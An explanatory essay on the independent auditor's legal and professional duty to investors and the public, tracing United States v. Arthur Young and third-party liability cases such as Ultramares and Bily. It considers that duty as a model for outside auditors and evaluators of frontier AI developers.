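# The auditor's duty to the public as a model for AI developers and AI evaluators

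## What is an independent audit, and what can it mean to owe someone a duty?

An independent auditor is an outside accountant who examines a company's financial statements and gives a public opinion on them. In the United States, federal law has required companies listed on stock exchanges to publish audited accounts for more than 90 years. The company hires and pays the auditor. Yet in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public, most of whom have never met the auditor.

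Some researchers now want a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence, in which outside professionals check the companies that build the most capable models and report to the public. Whether the auditor's duty suits that job depends on what "duty" means, which isn't obvious, and on what auditors do.

### How an audit works

Take an invented company, Tarn Valley Pumps, which makes irrigation pumps and sells its shares on a New York exchange. At the end of each year its managers draw up financial statements: what the company owns and owes, what it earned, where the cash went. They have to follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US rulebook on questions such as when a sale counts as a sale. The statements are the managers' work and remain their responsibility. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the basic US standard on what auditors must do, the auditor's responsibility is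 to express an opinion on them. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up to oversee the auditors of public companies.)

An outside firm, which we'll call Lowe & Pike, then audits the statements. Its team starts by working out where they are most likely to be wrong. If the managers' bonuses depend on profit and the company reports $40 million of unsold pumps, the team concentrates on that stock, because overstating it would raise profit. The team counts pumps in some of the warehouses, writes to dealers to ask whether they owe the amounts Tarn Valley has recorded, reads the leases, and questions the finance staff about their estimates. *All About Auditors* (2002), a guide for investors from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, lists the same basic methods: inspection, observation, inquiries and confirmations.

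Auditors check a sample of a company's records, not every invoice, and the PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires them to state in their report that they examined evidence "on a test basis". They seek "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is important enough to matter to someone using the accounts. Listing $9 million of pumps that do not exist would certainly be material, but a $900 slip in the travel budget would not.

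Readers often expect more than this. The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024), which adopted AS 1000, cites early research in which most investors preferred absolute assurance, and a later study in which the public expected auditors to review how well managers run the business. Accountants call the difference between what readers expect and what an audit provides the expectation gap. A reader could not learn from a clean audit of Tarn Valley whether its pumps work or its shares are cheap.

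### The four possible outcomes

If Lowe & Pike finds a material error, the managers can correct it before anything is published. Any error they leave uncorrected affects the auditor's report, which is addressed to the shareholders and the board of directors. The report can take four forms.

| Outcome | What the auditor concludes | How Tarn Valley might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified ("clean") opinion | The statements as a whole are fair in all material respects | The stock is there, the debts are real, and the accounts follow GAAP |
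| Qualified opinion | The statements are fair except for a specific matter | Managers leave two factory leases off the balance sheet, so debt looks too small |
| Adverse opinion | The statements as a whole are not fair | Managers value all property at an appraiser's guess and ignore future taxes, which distorts figures throughout the accounts |
| Disclaimer of opinion | The auditor cannot form an opinion | Nobody counted the pumps, and the records are too poor to reconstruct the number |

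The lease and stock-count examples follow model reports in the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which covers every outcome other than a clean opinion. The same bad lease accounting could earn a qualified or an adverse opinion, depending on how large the error is and how much of the accounts it affects. A qualified opinion must contain the word "except" or "exception", because the PCAOB considers a phrase like "subject to" too weak. In 1984 the Supreme Court's summary of the four outcomes still allowed for "subject to". An auditor who believes that the accounts are materially wrong cannot disclaim instead, and must give a qualified or adverse opinion and explain why. If Tarn Valley's managers lock the warehouse and so block a significant part of the work, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

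The type of opinion an auditor gives matters to investors and lenders because they often can't check a company's claims themselves. A bank deciding whether to lend against $40 million of pumps, for example, has no practical way to count them. Some evidence suggests that lenders act on what auditors write. Chen, He and colleagues (2016) compared loans to companies in the year after a clean opinion with loans in the year after a "modified" one. Companies with modified opinions paid an average of 0.17 percentage points more in interest, or $85,000 a year on a $50 million loan. They also borrowed less and more often had to put up collateral. Lenders charged nothing extra when the auditor had merely flagged an accounting change, but 1.07 percentage points more when the auditor doubted that the company could stay in business.

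In that study, "modified" means an unqualified opinion with explanatory language added, so the 17 basis points are a difference among companies that all received the best of the four opinions. For qualified and adverse opinions, the better evidence comes from China, where *Modified audit opinions and debt contracting* (2020) found that companies receiving them paid higher interest rates and had less long-term debt. Neither result isolates the effect of what the auditor wrote, because financially weak companies get both worse opinions and worse loans. But Chen and colleagues did find that auditors' warnings that a company might go out of business gave lenders new information about credit risk.

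US investors see little besides unqualified opinions. HKUST (2018), the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's summary of the same research, even describes unqualified opinions, with and without explanatory language, as the only two that auditors can produce. Auditors can issue others, but the public rarely sees them, partly because a listed company may be unable to use anything worse. Under *Going Concern Modifications*, a passage in the SEC's staff manual, a qualified opinion, adverse opinion or disclaimer about a company's survival does not satisfy the SEC's filing rules, even though auditing standards permit it. So the auditor's power lies largely in the threat of issuing a worse opinion, and the argument that matters takes place before publication, in a meeting between Lowe & Pike and Tarn Valley's finance chief.

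### Who pays, and who relies

The bank is not at that meeting, and neither is the retired teacher who is thinking of putting savings into Tarn Valley shares. Both will rely on the audit, but they can't see the auditor's working papers or tell whether Lowe & Pike gave way on the leases. The finance chief wants a clean opinion, on time, with few awkward questions, and speaks for the company that pays Lowe & Pike's fee and might not hire the firm again next year.

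The interests partly align. Munter (2021), in an SEC statement, points to research linking independent, high-quality audits to cheaper debt and equity, and notes that many companies published audited accounts before the law required it. Tarn Valley benefits when outsiders believe the auditor it pays. But outsiders will believe Lowe & Pike only if they think it would have refused to sign bad accounts, and a refusal would hurt the managers it deals with every day.

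### Four meanings of "duty"

One response to this problem is to declare that the auditor owes a duty to the outsiders. That could mean at least four things, and one can easily be true without the others.

The simplest kind of duty is contractual. Lowe & Pike signs a letter promising to complete the audit by March, and Tarn Valley promises a fee. If the firm walks away in February, Tarn Valley can sue. The bank generally cannot, because it was not a party to the contract, though courts make exceptions when the parties meant the contract to benefit a particular outsider. The two sides can agree on most terms, but not all. Under the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, a set of staff answers, an auditor is no longer independent if the client agrees to cover the cost of the auditor's own negligence. A consultant who writes a confidential sales forecast for Tarn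 Valley's managers has a purely contractual duty to give the company a competent forecast, and owes no duty to investors.

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable care toward a person, who may sue for harm caused by a breach. It can exist without any agreement between them. The driver of Tarn Valley's delivery truck owes one to every cyclist on the road. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid hitting cyclists, but does not have to be loyal to them or put their interests first. Suppose Lowe & Pike carelessly skips the stock count and signs a clean opinion, and the bank loses money because it lent $50 million against pumps that do not exist. Courts disagree on whether an auditor owes a duty of care to a lender that never hired it, so the bank may not be able to recover any of its loss. If Lowe & Pike had worked carefully and still missed a clever fraud, it would not have breached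 a duty of care, because reasonable assurance is not a guarantee.

A fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty, which binds one person to serve another's interests and forbids conflicts of interest and secret profits. Suppose Tarn Valley's founder left some shares in trust for a granddaughter. The trustee must manage them for her benefit and hand over any secret profit, even if she lost nothing by it. The trustee owes her these duties although she never signed a contract with the trustee. Lowe & Pike holds no property for the bank or the teacher, and it is hard to see how it could be loyal to each of them as a trustee would be. One investor may be selling Tarn Valley shares and want a high price while another is buying and wants a low one. A trustee with several beneficiaries also faces conflicts, but the trust deed identifies the beneficiaries, while no document lists the investing public. An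 auditor can be honest with all investors at once, but honesty is different from loyalty and less demanding. Lawyers sometimes use "quasi-fiduciary" for obligations that include some of the trustee's loyalty without the full relationship or its remedies.

The last kind of duty is the public duty, which a regulator or a profession enforces. AS 1000 opens by stating that the auditor has "a fundamental obligation to protect investors", which "transcends" the auditor's relationship with the company's managers and with the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. When the PCAOB proposed similar wording in 2023, several commenters, mostly audit firms and their allies, worried that it could create a new legal obligation to investors. The PCAOB kept the obligation and replied that it was reaffirming existing law and creating no "novel duty". So Lowe & Pike has an obligation to protect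 the teacher, but that obligation gives the teacher no new right to sue.

The regulator enforces the duty instead. According to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025), the board sets auditing standards, registers and inspects audit firms, and disciplines auditors who break the rules. *A Return to Roots*, a PCAOB speech on the draft of AS 1000, treats the duty to investors as a requirement that inspectors can check like any other. If the auditor skipped the stock count but every pump turns out to be there, nobody has lost money and so nobody can claim damages, but an inspector who opens the file can still start a disciplinary case. In May 2024 the SEC permanently suspended the audit firm BF Borgers over work that had gone into more than 1,500 company filings, and no investor had to prove a loss.

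The drawback is that the people the duty protects depend on someone else to enforce it, and the enforcer's priorities can change. The bulletin came from the PCAOB's Office of the Investor Advocate. In August 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board planned to close that office within weeks. Closing it would not by itself end inspections or discipline, but investors would lose an advocate inside the regulator.

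### The matching roles in AI

A frontier AI developer is in the position of Tarn Valley's managers. It builds the most capable general-purpose models and publishes its own account of what they can do and how it keeps them safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is at most a year behind the state of the art.

People often use "evaluator" and "auditor" interchangeably for outsiders who check AI developers, but the jobs differ. An AI evaluator tests a model. It might give the model 100 computer-hacking tasks and report that the model completed 62. An AI auditor reports whether a developer's claim is true, or whether the developer complies with a standard it has to meet. If a developer says it tests every new model for hacking ability before letting its own staff use it, the auditor would go through test records and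 access logs, interview employees, and then conclude whether the claim is true.

Evaluation and auditing overlap. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI systems or the organizations operating them, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. The audits they propose include both, with deep access to non-public information. An auditor may well need to rerun the hacking tests, but a firm that only runs those tests has not done an audit.

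The comparison with accounting is loose in other ways. AI has no equivalent of GAAP with decades of use behind it. Brundage and colleagues describe standards for outside assessment as nascent, and report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, of which the lowest already represents the best current practice and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, whereas Lowe & Pike must seek reasonable assurance against fraud in every audit. Tarn Valley's accounts also describe a year that is over, while a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. AI auditing does share accounting's problem of auditors being paid by the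 companies they audit, and Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives.

The public fits the comparison least well. Some people would rely on an AI audit much as the bank relies on Lowe & Pike: customers choosing a model, insurers, investors, and officials applying the AI audit laws that began to appear in 2026. But a criminal might use a model to steal a hospital patient's records. That patient never read an audit report, never chose the model, and may not know which company built it.

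## What did the Supreme Court decide in United States v. Arthur Young?

*United States v. Arthur Young* was a dispute between the federal government, an oil company and the company's auditor over whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, could read the auditor's private notes on the company's taxes. The Supreme Court ruled that it could. No investor or lender took part in the case, and nobody claimed that an audit had gone wrong. The Court made its remarks about the auditor's allegiance to the public while deciding who could read the notes, so it matters what role those remarks played in its argument.

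### A summons for the auditor's files

Arthur Young & Co., then one of the eight largest US accounting firms, had audited Amerada Hess since 1971. In 1975 the IRS began a routine audit of Amerada's tax returns for 1972 to 1974. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, that audit revealed questionable payments of $7,830 from a "special disbursement account", and the IRS then opened a criminal investigation. Chief Judge Feinberg (1982) gave a different account in *United States of America v. Arthur Young & Company*, the appeals court's opinion in the same case. In 1976, amid publicity about American companies paying bribes abroad, Amerada's board set up a committee to look for wrongdoing and hired Arthur Young and a law firm to investigate. They found only minor improprieties, but these apparently prompted the criminal investigation.

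In April 1978 the IRS issued a summons for all of Arthur Young's Amerada files, about a quarter of a million pages. Amerada told the firm not to comply, and the government went to court.

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the only documents still in dispute were the tax accrual workpapers. Auditors prepare these when checking the money a company must set aside in its accounts for tax it may turn out to owe. Suppose Tarn Valley Pumps claims a deduction that saves it $2 million, and its tax staff estimate a 40% chance that the IRS would defeat the claim. Tarn Valley would multiply the two figures and set aside $800,000, a method that *United States of America v. Textron Inc. and Subsidiaries* (Boudin, 2009) describes another company using. Its published accounts would show only the total for all such items. To check that total, its auditor, Lowe & Pike, has to find the doubtful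 items, ask what management thinks of each one and work out the worst case, and it records what it learns in the workpapers.

Such papers show the IRS the weak points in a tax return. They may also record what the company would accept to end a dispute. In the official transcript of the Supreme Court oral argument in *United States v. Arthur Young & Company* (1984), Arthur Young's lawyer, Carl Liggio, imagines a client who plans to settle at "60 cents on the dollar". A tax inspector who had read that would have little reason to accept less.

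### The appeals court's compromise

The trial judge ordered Arthur Young to hand over nearly everything. The appeals court agreed about the ordinary audit workpapers but refused, by two votes to one, to enforce the summons for the tax accrual papers. Feinberg reasoned that the securities laws depend on managers talking freely to their auditors. If the IRS could read whatever they said, a prudent company "might not be perfectly candid". The auditor would then know less, and investors would get less reliable accounts. He thought the IRS would lose little without the papers, because it could already see the company's books and the papers would only save it some time.

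He took his remedy, "work-product" protection, from *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), in which the Supreme Court had protected the notes lawyers make when preparing a case. The IRS could still get an auditor's tax papers if it alleged fraud or showed a real need, for example because a fire had destroyed the company's records.

Judge Newman dissented. He argued that privileges usually encourage conversations that the law does not require, such as those with a spouse or a lawyer. Companies already had to tell their auditors the truth, so he thought his colleagues were perhaps the first judges to create a privilege to help people comply with existing duties. Newman also thought that a company that lost a tax dispute would pay only what it had owed all along. Feinberg answered that most disputes end in compromise, and that making one side reveal its settlement position would give the other an advantage.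 Feinberg's argument was stronger on this point, but whether tax bargaining is fair is a separate question from whether accounts are accurate.

### Why the Supreme Court reversed

Chief Justice Burger's opinion for a unanimous Court, issued in March 1984, began with the statute that lets the IRS examine any records that "may be relevant" to a tax inquiry. The Court read "may be" to include records of only potential relevance, and an auditor's notes on the doubtful parts of a tax return easily qualify. It said courts should not narrow the IRS's power without "unambiguous directions from Congress", and it found none.

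No existing privilege covered the papers either. In *Couch v. United States* (1973), the Court had stated that federal law recognizes no confidential accountant-client privilege. The appeals court had described its new rule as a way to protect the auditor's work, but the rule's aim was to get clients to talk to their auditors, so it seemed to the justices much like the privilege that *Couch* had ruled out.

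The remaining argument compared auditors with lawyers. A lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, and has to present the client's case in the best possible light. *Hickman* protects a lawyer's notes because an advocate can't prepare properly if the other side can read them. An independent auditor has no case to present. Newman had already pointed out that a lawyer may still defend a client in court who holds back facts, but an auditor must decline to certify the accounts of a client who blocks the inquiry.

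Amerada's lawyer had also argued that it was unfair to make a taxpayer reveal its private thoughts to an adversary. The Court replied that the SEC or a private plaintiff in a securities lawsuit could obtain the same papers, and it saw no sound reason to give the IRS less access. The IRS had also adopted guidelines under which its staff would ask for tax accrual papers only in "unusual circumstances". The Court concluded that any different balance between tax collection and frank audits should come from Congress.

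### Would clients stop talking?

The appeals court had wanted secrecy so that clients would be candid with their auditors. The Supreme Court thought the threat of a bad report would keep them candid. It said that an auditor can't just accept a client's word that the tax reserve is large enough, and can't give a clean opinion if they believe that managers are holding something back. In the Court's view, "responsible corporate management" would not risk losing a clean opinion to hide a doubtful tax position.

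The justices had raised this argument with Liggio in January. Justice Powell asked him whether clients would conceal information. Liggio said they would not, but they would volunteer less, and auditing them would be "like pulling teeth". Justice Stevens thought an auditor could always get the information by refusing to certify, and suggested that the real worry was about what appeared in the file. Liggio conceded that he would qualify his opinion if he lacked adequate information, but only if he thought the accounts might be materially wrong.

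That concession helps show when the Court's reply works. If a tax item is too small to make the accounts materially wrong, silence about it does investors little harm. If the item is large and the auditor knows that information is missing, the threat of a bad report is strong. The problem is a large item that the auditor never hears about. Kline (1986) made this objection in detail in a *Cornell Law Review* note, *United States v Arthur Young & Co*. Clients rarely refuse to answer, but they become slower to volunteer information, and an auditor has no complete independent list of possible tax debts to check their answers against. Suppose Tarn Valley's finance chief answers every question truthfully but never mentions a leasing deal that could cost $5 million in extra tax. If Lowe & Pike's tests miss the deal, the firm will think it has all the information and will sign a clean opinion.

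It is much harder to say how often this happens. Liggio told the justices that it had already happened when the IRS began demanding these papers, and he cited a 1981 study by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own association. The government's lawyer, Mark Levy, called the appeals court's reasoning speculative, though he acknowledged that some companies might become less forthcoming. Kline, who wanted Congress to create a privilege, conceded two years after the ruling that its effect on candor was still uncertain. Given this evidence, the Court had good reason not to invent a privilege. But it also wrote that the auditor's public obligation "assures" the integrity of the securities markets, and it offered no data to support that claim.

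Auditors might also change what they write down. Kline suggested they could review the doubtful items and then put only a general memorandum in the file. The IRS would then have no guide to those items, but anyone who later wanted to check the audit would also have less information.

### The "public watchdog" passage

In the passage that made the case famous, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted auditors with lawyers. It wrote that an independent auditor who certifies a company's public reports takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client" and owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public. The Court said this "public watchdog" function requires "total independence from the client at all times" and "complete fidelity to the public trust".

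The public responsibility comes from the task of certifying public reports. An accountant who advises a company on a merger therefore does not have it, even if the same accountant audits another company the next day. When the justices asked about lawyers who do audits and accountants who give tax advice, Levy again said that what counted was the role the person was performing. He even said the case would be no different if the SEC chose the auditors or did the audits itself. One justice doubted that companies would be as open with the SEC as with the people "who they thought were their own accountants".

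The phrase "ultimate allegiance" is stranger. "Ultimate" implies that the auditor owes the client something too, but must put creditors, stockholders and would-be investors first when their interests conflict with the client's. Those groups often want different things from one another, though. The Court also left out the IRS, although Levy had argued that the auditor's "paramount duty" was to the public, "including the Government". Amerada's stockholders stood to lose from the ruling, since their company would pay any extra tax. Allegiance to stockholders can hardly explain why an auditor should give the IRS workpapers that would help it tax their company. At most, it explains why the auditor is not the managers' advocate.

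An auditor can't literally have "total independence" from a client that hires and pays it, and the Court did not propose to change who pays. The detailed rules on independence come from Congress, regulators and the profession. Judging by a footnote, the justices were mainly concerned here with appearance. They wrote that investors must perceive accounts as accurate, and that keeping the auditor's papers secret would make the auditor look like an advocate for the client. Kline replied that disclosure could make the auditor look like an arm of the IRS instead. He added that 20 states gave accountant-client communications some protection, apparently without damaging public confidence in auditors. Both arguments about appearances are weak because neither side had measured that confidence.

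The Court did not call the auditor a fiduciary or give the public any remedy for a breach, although "fidelity to the public trust" sounds like the law of trustees. In the sentence after that phrase, it described the auditor as a "disinterested analyst charged with public obligations". A trustee has to take the beneficiary's side, while a disinterested analyst takes nobody's. "Analyst" is the better description of what Lowe & Pike does when it counts pumps.

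Most of the passage on the auditor's public obligation is probably dictum, meaning that it was not necessary to the decision and does not bind later courts. The statute and *Couch* would probably have been enough, since Congress had not directed courts to protect the papers and no existing privilege covered them. To answer the argument from *Hickman*, the Court needed to show only that an auditor is not an advocate. A land surveyor is not an advocate either, and owes the public no allegiance. The public obligation did support the Court's reply to the concern that clients would withhold information, because the threat of an unfavorable opinion is effective only if the auditor is bound to carry it out. But an ordinary professional obligation to check the figures would have supported that reply equally well.

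The decision was about access to documents. It gave investors no right to sue, and other law determines whether outsiders can recover money from a careless auditor.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of the auditor as a public watchdog is older than the Court's decision. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the need for independent auditors by requiring public companies to have their accounts certified. The U.S. Senate's *Summary of The Accounting Establishment* (1976), written by the staff of a subcommittee chaired by Lee Metcalf, interpreted these laws as serving the public, "for whose benefit Congress established the position of independent auditor".

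The Senate staff, though, thought that auditors, who were supposed to be watchdogs, had become advocates. The staff found "little evidence" that the eight largest accounting firms, Arthur Young among them, served the public or were independent of their clients. Those firms audited 85% of the 2,641 companies on the New York and American stock exchanges. They also sold their clients consulting services and argued for their clients' political interests, including bigger investment tax credits and more generous depreciation rules.

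Eight years later the Supreme Court, which did not cite the study, wrote as though auditors already were what the Senate staff had wanted them to be. It declared them totally independent of their clients. That is awkward, because all seven of the other big firms, along with the AICPA, had filed briefs on the same side as Amerada Hess, the client in the case. They argued that secrecy would keep clients candid and so protect investors, and they may well have believed it.

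The Court had closer models for its wording than the Senate study. Newman had written in his 1982 dissent that an auditor's responsibilities to the public "far transcend" the private employment relationship, and Levy had already used the phrase "paramount duty".

### After 1984

Congress later gave tax advice from an authorized practitioner the same confidentiality it would have coming from a lawyer, in a July 1998 provision set out in the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality privileges relating to taxpayer communications* (2006). The privilege covers only noncriminal matters before the IRS or a federal court, and generally not tax shelters, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Client communications protected by Sec. 7525* (2018). The client must also have sought advice and expected confidentiality, which is not the case when an auditor checks a tax reserve. The privilege therefore protects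 accountants' work as tax advisers, the role in which they most resemble lawyers, and probably would not cover the papers in *Arthur Young*.

The next major dispute was over papers that a company had written itself. In nine deals, a subsidiary of Textron, an aerospace and defense group, bought equipment from foreign utilities or transit operators and leased it back to them the same day. The IRS classed the deals as possible tax shelters and issued a summons for the spreadsheets in which Textron's tax department estimated its chances in a dispute. For some items, the department had put the IRS's chance of winning at 100%. The trial judge held that Textron had waived both the attorney-client privilege and the 1998 privilege by showing the spreadsheets to its auditor, Ernst & Young. He still protected them as work product, because Textron would have needed no reserve without the prospect of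 a dispute.

A first panel of appeals judges agreed with him. They thought *Arthur Young* was irrelevant, partly because Textron was not asking for a new privilege, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Textron Appeal* explained. In 2009 a larger panel threw out that ruling and decided for the IRS, three to two. Boudin, writing for the majority, held that Textron had prepared the papers to support its accounts and satisfy its auditor, not for use in litigation. He answered the concern that companies would now write less down with the Supreme Court's 1984 argument that the law requires such papers and that sensible managers would not risk a bad audit opinion to cover a doubtful tax position. He did not use the watchdog passage, which would have been hard to apply because Textron's own tax lawyers owed the investing public no allegiance.

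Judge Torruella's dissent identified a gap in that answer. Accounting rules require a company to report a total reserve and have some evidence for it, but they do not explicitly require a written estimate of the odds on every item. Lawyers who know that the IRS may read their estimates can give the auditor something vaguer without lying or refusing to answer, which makes the old worry about silent clients more plausible.

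The IRS has limited the damage by asking for less than the courts allow. After the Enron scandal, it sought these papers only from companies that had used a type of tax-avoidance transaction on its list, which had fewer than three dozen entries in 2009. Perkins Coie, another law firm, noted that the IRS's policy of restraint was older than *Arthur Young*. But Kline had warned in 1986 that courts would not hold the IRS to such policies, so companies depend on its goodwill.

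Courts have not treated accountants as their clients' opponents, either. McGuireWoods' *Accountants Implicate Subtle Privilege and Work Product Issues* (2020) describes it as well settled that a company can show genuine litigation papers to an accountant who is not its adversary without losing protection for them. This rule fits the idea of the auditor as a disinterested analyst better than the idea of the auditor as a watchdog.

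The watchdog language has had its clearest effect among regulators. The word "transcends" in AS 1000 closely follows the Court's phrase of 40 years earlier, and PCAOB inspectors can now hold auditors to a principle that the Court did not need to reach its result.

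## Can investors and lenders sue an auditor they never hired?

Investors and lenders can sue if the auditor committed fraud. If the auditor was only careless, they usually lose unless it knew beforehand about the kind of deal in which they would rely on its report. Judges have disagreed since the 1930s about how much the auditor must have known, and Congress has written separate rules for people who buy shares and bonds.

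Suppose Tarn Valley Pumps goes bankrupt and the bank loses $30 million of the $50 million it lent the company after Lowe & Pike skipped the stock count. Assume the bank read the clean opinion and can prove that the audit was careless and that it would not have made the loan had it known the truth. Tarn Valley has nothing left, so Lowe & Pike is the only party worth suing.

### Ultramares and liability without limit

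The classic ruling against lenders who sue an auditor they never hired is *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, written by Cardozo (1931) for New York's highest court. Fred Stern & Co. borrowed heavily to import rubber. In February 1924 its auditors, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of $1.07 million, although the company was insolvent. A junior accountant had just totaled what customers owed when a Stern employee added $706,843 of invented sales. The junior included the figure, and nobody at Touche checked it. The 17 invoices behind it had no shipping numbers, and a glance at them would have shown that something was wrong. The auditors had also learned that Stern had pledged the same customer debts to as many as four banks at once, but they accepted an employee's explanation.

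Ultramares, a finance company, insisted on a certified balance sheet before it would lend to Stern. It received one of 32 numbered copies that the auditors had supplied. The auditors knew Stern would show the copies to lenders, but nobody had told them about Ultramares or any particular loan. Stern collapsed within a year, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence.

Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit negligent, but he held that the auditors owed Ultramares no duty of care. Otherwise, he wrote, a "thoughtless slip or blunder" might expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Suppose Lowe & Pike charges Tarn Valley $1 million for an audit. Tarn Valley can show the report to anyone, and over the next year two banks, a steel supplier and a company that wants to buy Tarn Valley might rely on it in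 deals worth $300 million. Lowe & Pike did not choose those deals and could not take them into account when it set its fee.

Cardozo also argued against liability because an auditor with a separate duty to investors would have to be suspicious of its own client, and might have to reject explanations that would satisfy an auditor working for the client alone. He wrote that public accountants are "public only in the sense" that anyone can hire them. In 1984, however, the U.S. Supreme Court said the law already required auditors to be suspicious of their clients and to serve the public.

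Cardozo left third parties two ways to sue. The first came from *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which a bean seller hired public weighers to weigh a shipment and give the buyer a copy of the certificate. The weighers got the weight wrong and had to repay the buyer's overpayment, because informing the buyer was the "end and aim of the transaction". The second was fraud, and the court ordered a new trial on that claim. The auditors had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books, but a jury might find that they had no idea whether it did. If an audit is careless enough, a jury may also infer that the auditors never believed in it. If Lowe & Pike tells readers that it counted the pumps when it did not, the bank has a good claim even under *Ultramares*.

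### New York's near-contract test

*Credit Alliance v. Andersen* (1985) restated New York's rule on when an accountant is liable to someone with whom it has no "privity", the legal relationship between the parties to a contract. An outsider now has to show that the auditor knew its client would use the report for a particular purpose, knew that a particular party would rely on it for that purpose, and did something that linked the auditor to that party and showed that the auditor understood the reliance.

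The court decided two lenders' cases together. Credit Alliance lost because the auditor had never dealt with it or agreed to prepare anything for it. European American Bank could go ahead with its claim because its borrower's auditors had met and talked with the bank throughout the loan.

The linking condition is strict. In *Security Pacific v. Peat Marwick*, decided in 1992 in an opinion by Bellacosa, a lender that had joined in a $50 million credit line for a retail chain claimed to have lost at least $8 million. Before issuing their audit opinion, the auditors had noted in their papers that the chain was negotiating with Security Pacific for at least $40 million. A Security Pacific executive phoned the audit partner, said the lender would rely on the audit, and was told that a clean opinion was coming. The court held that one unsolicited call was not enough. It agreed with the trial judge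 that otherwise every lender would make such a call to turn the auditor into a guarantor.

Hancock, dissenting in *Security Pacific*, called the result "one of the most forbidding legal barriers in the country" to accountants' liability. The majority fairly pointed out that the auditors had finished their fieldwork before the call. But the auditors knew who the lender was, roughly how much it might lend and why it wanted the report. Little about their exposure was indeterminate, yet New York law still protected them.

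### Section 552 and the limited group

Many other states follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that binds nobody until a court adopts it. *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (Lucas, 1992), the leading California case, quotes the section and its examples at length. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false business information is liable to the person or "limited group" they intend to guide, or know their client intends to guide. The loss must come from a transaction that the supplier knew the information would influence, or from one much like it.

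Under this test the auditor doesn't need to know the lender's name. If a client says it wants the audit to get a $50,000 loan, the auditor is liable to whichever bank makes the loan, even if the client named a different one. But if the auditor agreed to the work on the understanding that only one specified bank would see the report, the auditor isn't liable to other lenders who see it. An auditor who does an ordinary annual audit, knowing only that companies tend to show such reports to lenders, isn't liable to those lenders either.

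The distinction exists because an auditor who knows who will rely on the report can respond to the risk. If Tarn Valley mentions a $50 million loan, Lowe & Pike can charge more, check the stock twice or turn down the job. But the rule also gives auditors a reason not to ask. Kennard, dissenting in *Bily*, objected that it "penalizes knowledge and rewards ignorance", because an auditor can arrange with the client not to be told who will read the report.

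### New Jersey tries foreseeability

Writing for the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Rosenblum v. Adler*, Schreiber (1983) took a much broader view. Harry and Barry Rosenblum had sold their catalog showrooms to Giant Stores, a discount chain, for Giant shares that became worthless. Giant had recorded assets it did not own and left out large debts, but its auditor, Touche Ross, had given it clean opinions.

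Schreiber asked why auditors should have a protection that manufacturers had lost decades earlier. A company that carelessly makes a dangerous product is liable to people who never dealt with it, and New Jersey courts had extended such claims to purely financial losses. He concluded that an auditor owes a duty of care to anyone it should reasonably expect to receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose and rely on them. A *Cornell Law Review* note, *Rosenblum, Inc v Adler*, called the decision the first in the United States to make accountants liable to foreseeable outsiders in this way.

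The words "from the company" greatly narrowed who could sue. A fund manager who got Giant's accounts from a stockbroker was just as foreseeable as the Rosenblums but had no claim. Lucas later complained that Schreiber offered no principle for that limit, and he was right. The limit looks like a concession to Cardozo's worry, which the court had just dismissed.

Wisconsin's high court adopted the foreseeability rule the same year, and Mississippi's endorsed it in 1987, but few others followed. New Jersey's legislature later cut the rule back. NJCPA's *The Privity Law*, a page from the state's society of accountants, dates the new statute to March 17, 1995, and the statute covered only later transactions. The New Jersey Supreme Court has since read it strictly. According to the Gibbons Law Alert, an appeals court had allowed a claim if the auditor learned at any point during the job that an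 outsider would rely on its work. The Supreme Court reversed because the legislature had wanted to "restore the concept of privity".

The Massachusetts ruling reprinted in the casebook chapter *B. Economic Harm* also turned foreseeability down, quoting Cardozo's sentence about indeterminate liability.

### Bily and Caparo

The plaintiffs in *Bily* had invested in Osborne Computer, which made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. In February 1983 its auditor, Arthur Young, gave a clean opinion on accounts that showed a $69,000 profit on sales of more than $68 million. An Arthur Young partner handed the company 100 printed sets. The investors' expert later put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million and listed over 40 faults in the audit. A senior member of the audit team had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended a letter to the board about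 weak controls, but more senior staff did not send one. Osborne filed for bankruptcy in September 1983. A jury cleared Arthur Young of fraud and negligent misrepresentation, but awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence.

The California Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to two. Lucas held that only the client can sue for negligence in the audit itself. Outsiders who fall within section 552 can sue for negligent misrepresentation, but must show they justifiably relied on a false statement in the audit report. Victims of deliberate fraud can sue if the auditor should have foreseen their reliance. Lucas left open whether an outsider named in the contract between auditor and client might count as a client, so the bank might protect itself by asking to be named there.

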